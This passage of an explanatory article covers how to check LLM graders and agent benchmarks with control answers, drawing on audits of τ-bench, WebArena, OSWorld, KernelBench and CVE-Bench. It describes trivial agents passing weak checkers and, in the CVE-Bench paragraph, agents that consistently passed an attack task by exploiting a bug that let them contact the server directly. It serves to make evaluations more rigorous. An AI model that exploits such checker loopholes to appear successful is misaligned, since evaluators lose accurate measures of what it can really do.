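The grader's written reasons are also worth reading for the second pattern. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the grader's explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the zeros.

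With this prompt, the right score for a damaged copy is unclear because the rubric awards partial credit and the harsh instruction forbids it. The tester has to decide which rule applies before labelling the control. Such controls are worth writing because an instructor who tries to label one will notice the contradiction before it harms a student.

The second exam, on machine learning, shows why full-mark controls aren't enough. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 models gave too many points. The harsh instruction made ten models worse but brought seven closer to the human marks, because it offset some of the excess points. A grader that gives too many points will still give the reference solution full marks, so only a damaged copy of it can show that the grader deducts too little.

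A smaller study found that commercial models graded too strictly. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations mark 28 discrete-mathematics exam papers. Their first prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, which led to harsh deductions for partly correct work. A more generous prompt reduced the average error per question for all six, for example from 2.29 points to 1.87 for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking. They wrote the second prompt after seeing the first results, so the improvement may be smaller on a new exam. With the second prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total scores were closer to the human ones on average, but their correlation with the human scores fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

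Habibullah and colleagues advise instructors never to tell a grader to withhold credit, and to test several prompts, including ones they write themselves. Training also helped, because after five small models were trained on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams, the harsh prompts raised the average error by at most about 0.3 points.

### Agents that do nothing

Benchmarks for AI agents also have natural control answers. A known good solution serves as the correct answer, and an agent that does nothing is the closest thing to an unrelated reply.

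Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks. One of them, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Some of its requests are impossible on purpose, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as a success if the customer database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns immediately passes:

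| Agent | Airline tasks | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, which is worse than doing nothing. τ-bench also has a stricter score that counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all of several attempts. The useless agents' figures in the table stay the same however many attempts it requires, so these agents look perfectly consistent.

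These mistakes came from a program, not a language model. It compared the database with its expected state, and the comparison was too easy to satisfy. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in an LLM grader on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Some of its tasks have "N/A" as the reference answer, and the grader accepts an empty reply to them. An empty reply is a risky control here because it arguably means much the same as "N/A". The expected verdict should depend on whether the task requires the agent to say that no answer exists.

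In a second, clearer WebArena example, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the LLM grader accepted it. Submitting wrong numbers as controls would show how often the grader accepts them.

It is important to keep the two kinds of checker apart, because they need different repairs and often different controls:

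| Benchmark | What went wrong | Checker | Control that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Doing nothing counts as success | Program | An agent that does nothing |
| WebArena | An empty reply passes on "N/A" tasks | LLM grader | An empty reply |
| WebArena | 45 + 8 minutes passes for 63 | LLM grader | A wrong number |
| WebArena | An answer with irrelevant text added passes | Program | An agent that lists everything |
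| OSWorld (computer use) | Right actions fail because websites have changed | Program | A known good solution |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Faulty code passes weak tests | Program | A good solution with a planted bug |

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates success by 1.4% to 5.2%. They attribute this to string matching in one part of the paper and to both string matching and the LLM grader in another, so it isn't clear how much of the error comes from the LLM grader.

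Known good solutions are most useful for finding tasks that have broken over time. In OSWorld's Chrome browser section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. The benchmark had no scripts that solved the tasks automatically. Such scripts would have begun to fail as soon as the pages changed.

The same control would have missed the fault in KernelBench. Its tests vary the numbers in the data but not the data's shape or memory layout, so some incorrect code passes along with the correct code. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstates the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Running a perfect solution or an idle agent through the tests doesn't show how they handle nearly correct code.

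Zhu and others built CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack websites. In trial runs to check that its tasks worked as intended, the researchers noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make the target website contact a server, but a bug let them contact it directly. After the researchers blocked direct access, measured success fell by 10%.

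### Later audits and published advice

Later audits have looked for other errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and classifies each as a real failure, a success that the checker wrongly rejected, a broken task or a case with insufficient evidence. This method can find false rejections that a test with a known good solution would miss, because agents succeed in ways that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee. It can't find false acceptances, because every run in the sample had been scored as a failure, but testing with an idle agent can find some of those.

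Anthropic's engineering guide to agent evaluations describes a task from τ²-bench, a related benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected solution. The benchmark marked this as a failure. Using the expected solution as a control would not have shown that the checker was too narrow, because that solution would have passed. The guide also recommends running each task several times, because a model's output varies between runs.

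A grader's verdicts can also change between identical runs. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a way to build benchmarks automatically, reports changes in up to one verdict in six. An LLM grader may therefore pass an important control by luck, so the control is worth running more than once. A program-based checker should give the same result on a fixed control every time unless its environment changes.

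The most detailed published advice is a checklist by Zhu and colleagues. They recommend that benchmark designers provide an automatic solver to prove the tasks are possible, and publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. They also recommend testing any language model used as a grader for accuracy, consistency, agreement with people and resistance to replies designed to fool it. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all the reporting criteria. OSWorld had neither a solver nor a trivial agent's score, and KernelBench had a solver but no trivial agent's score.

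Such checks can be tested by running them on a deliberately broken grader. *Benchmark Factory* tested two such graders, one that read only the coding agent's own account of its work and not the code, and another that saw the code and the task but no reference. Both put the results in the expected order, so a check on ranking alone would have passed them. They failed because they scored almost everything between 0.90 and 1.00, above the allowed range.
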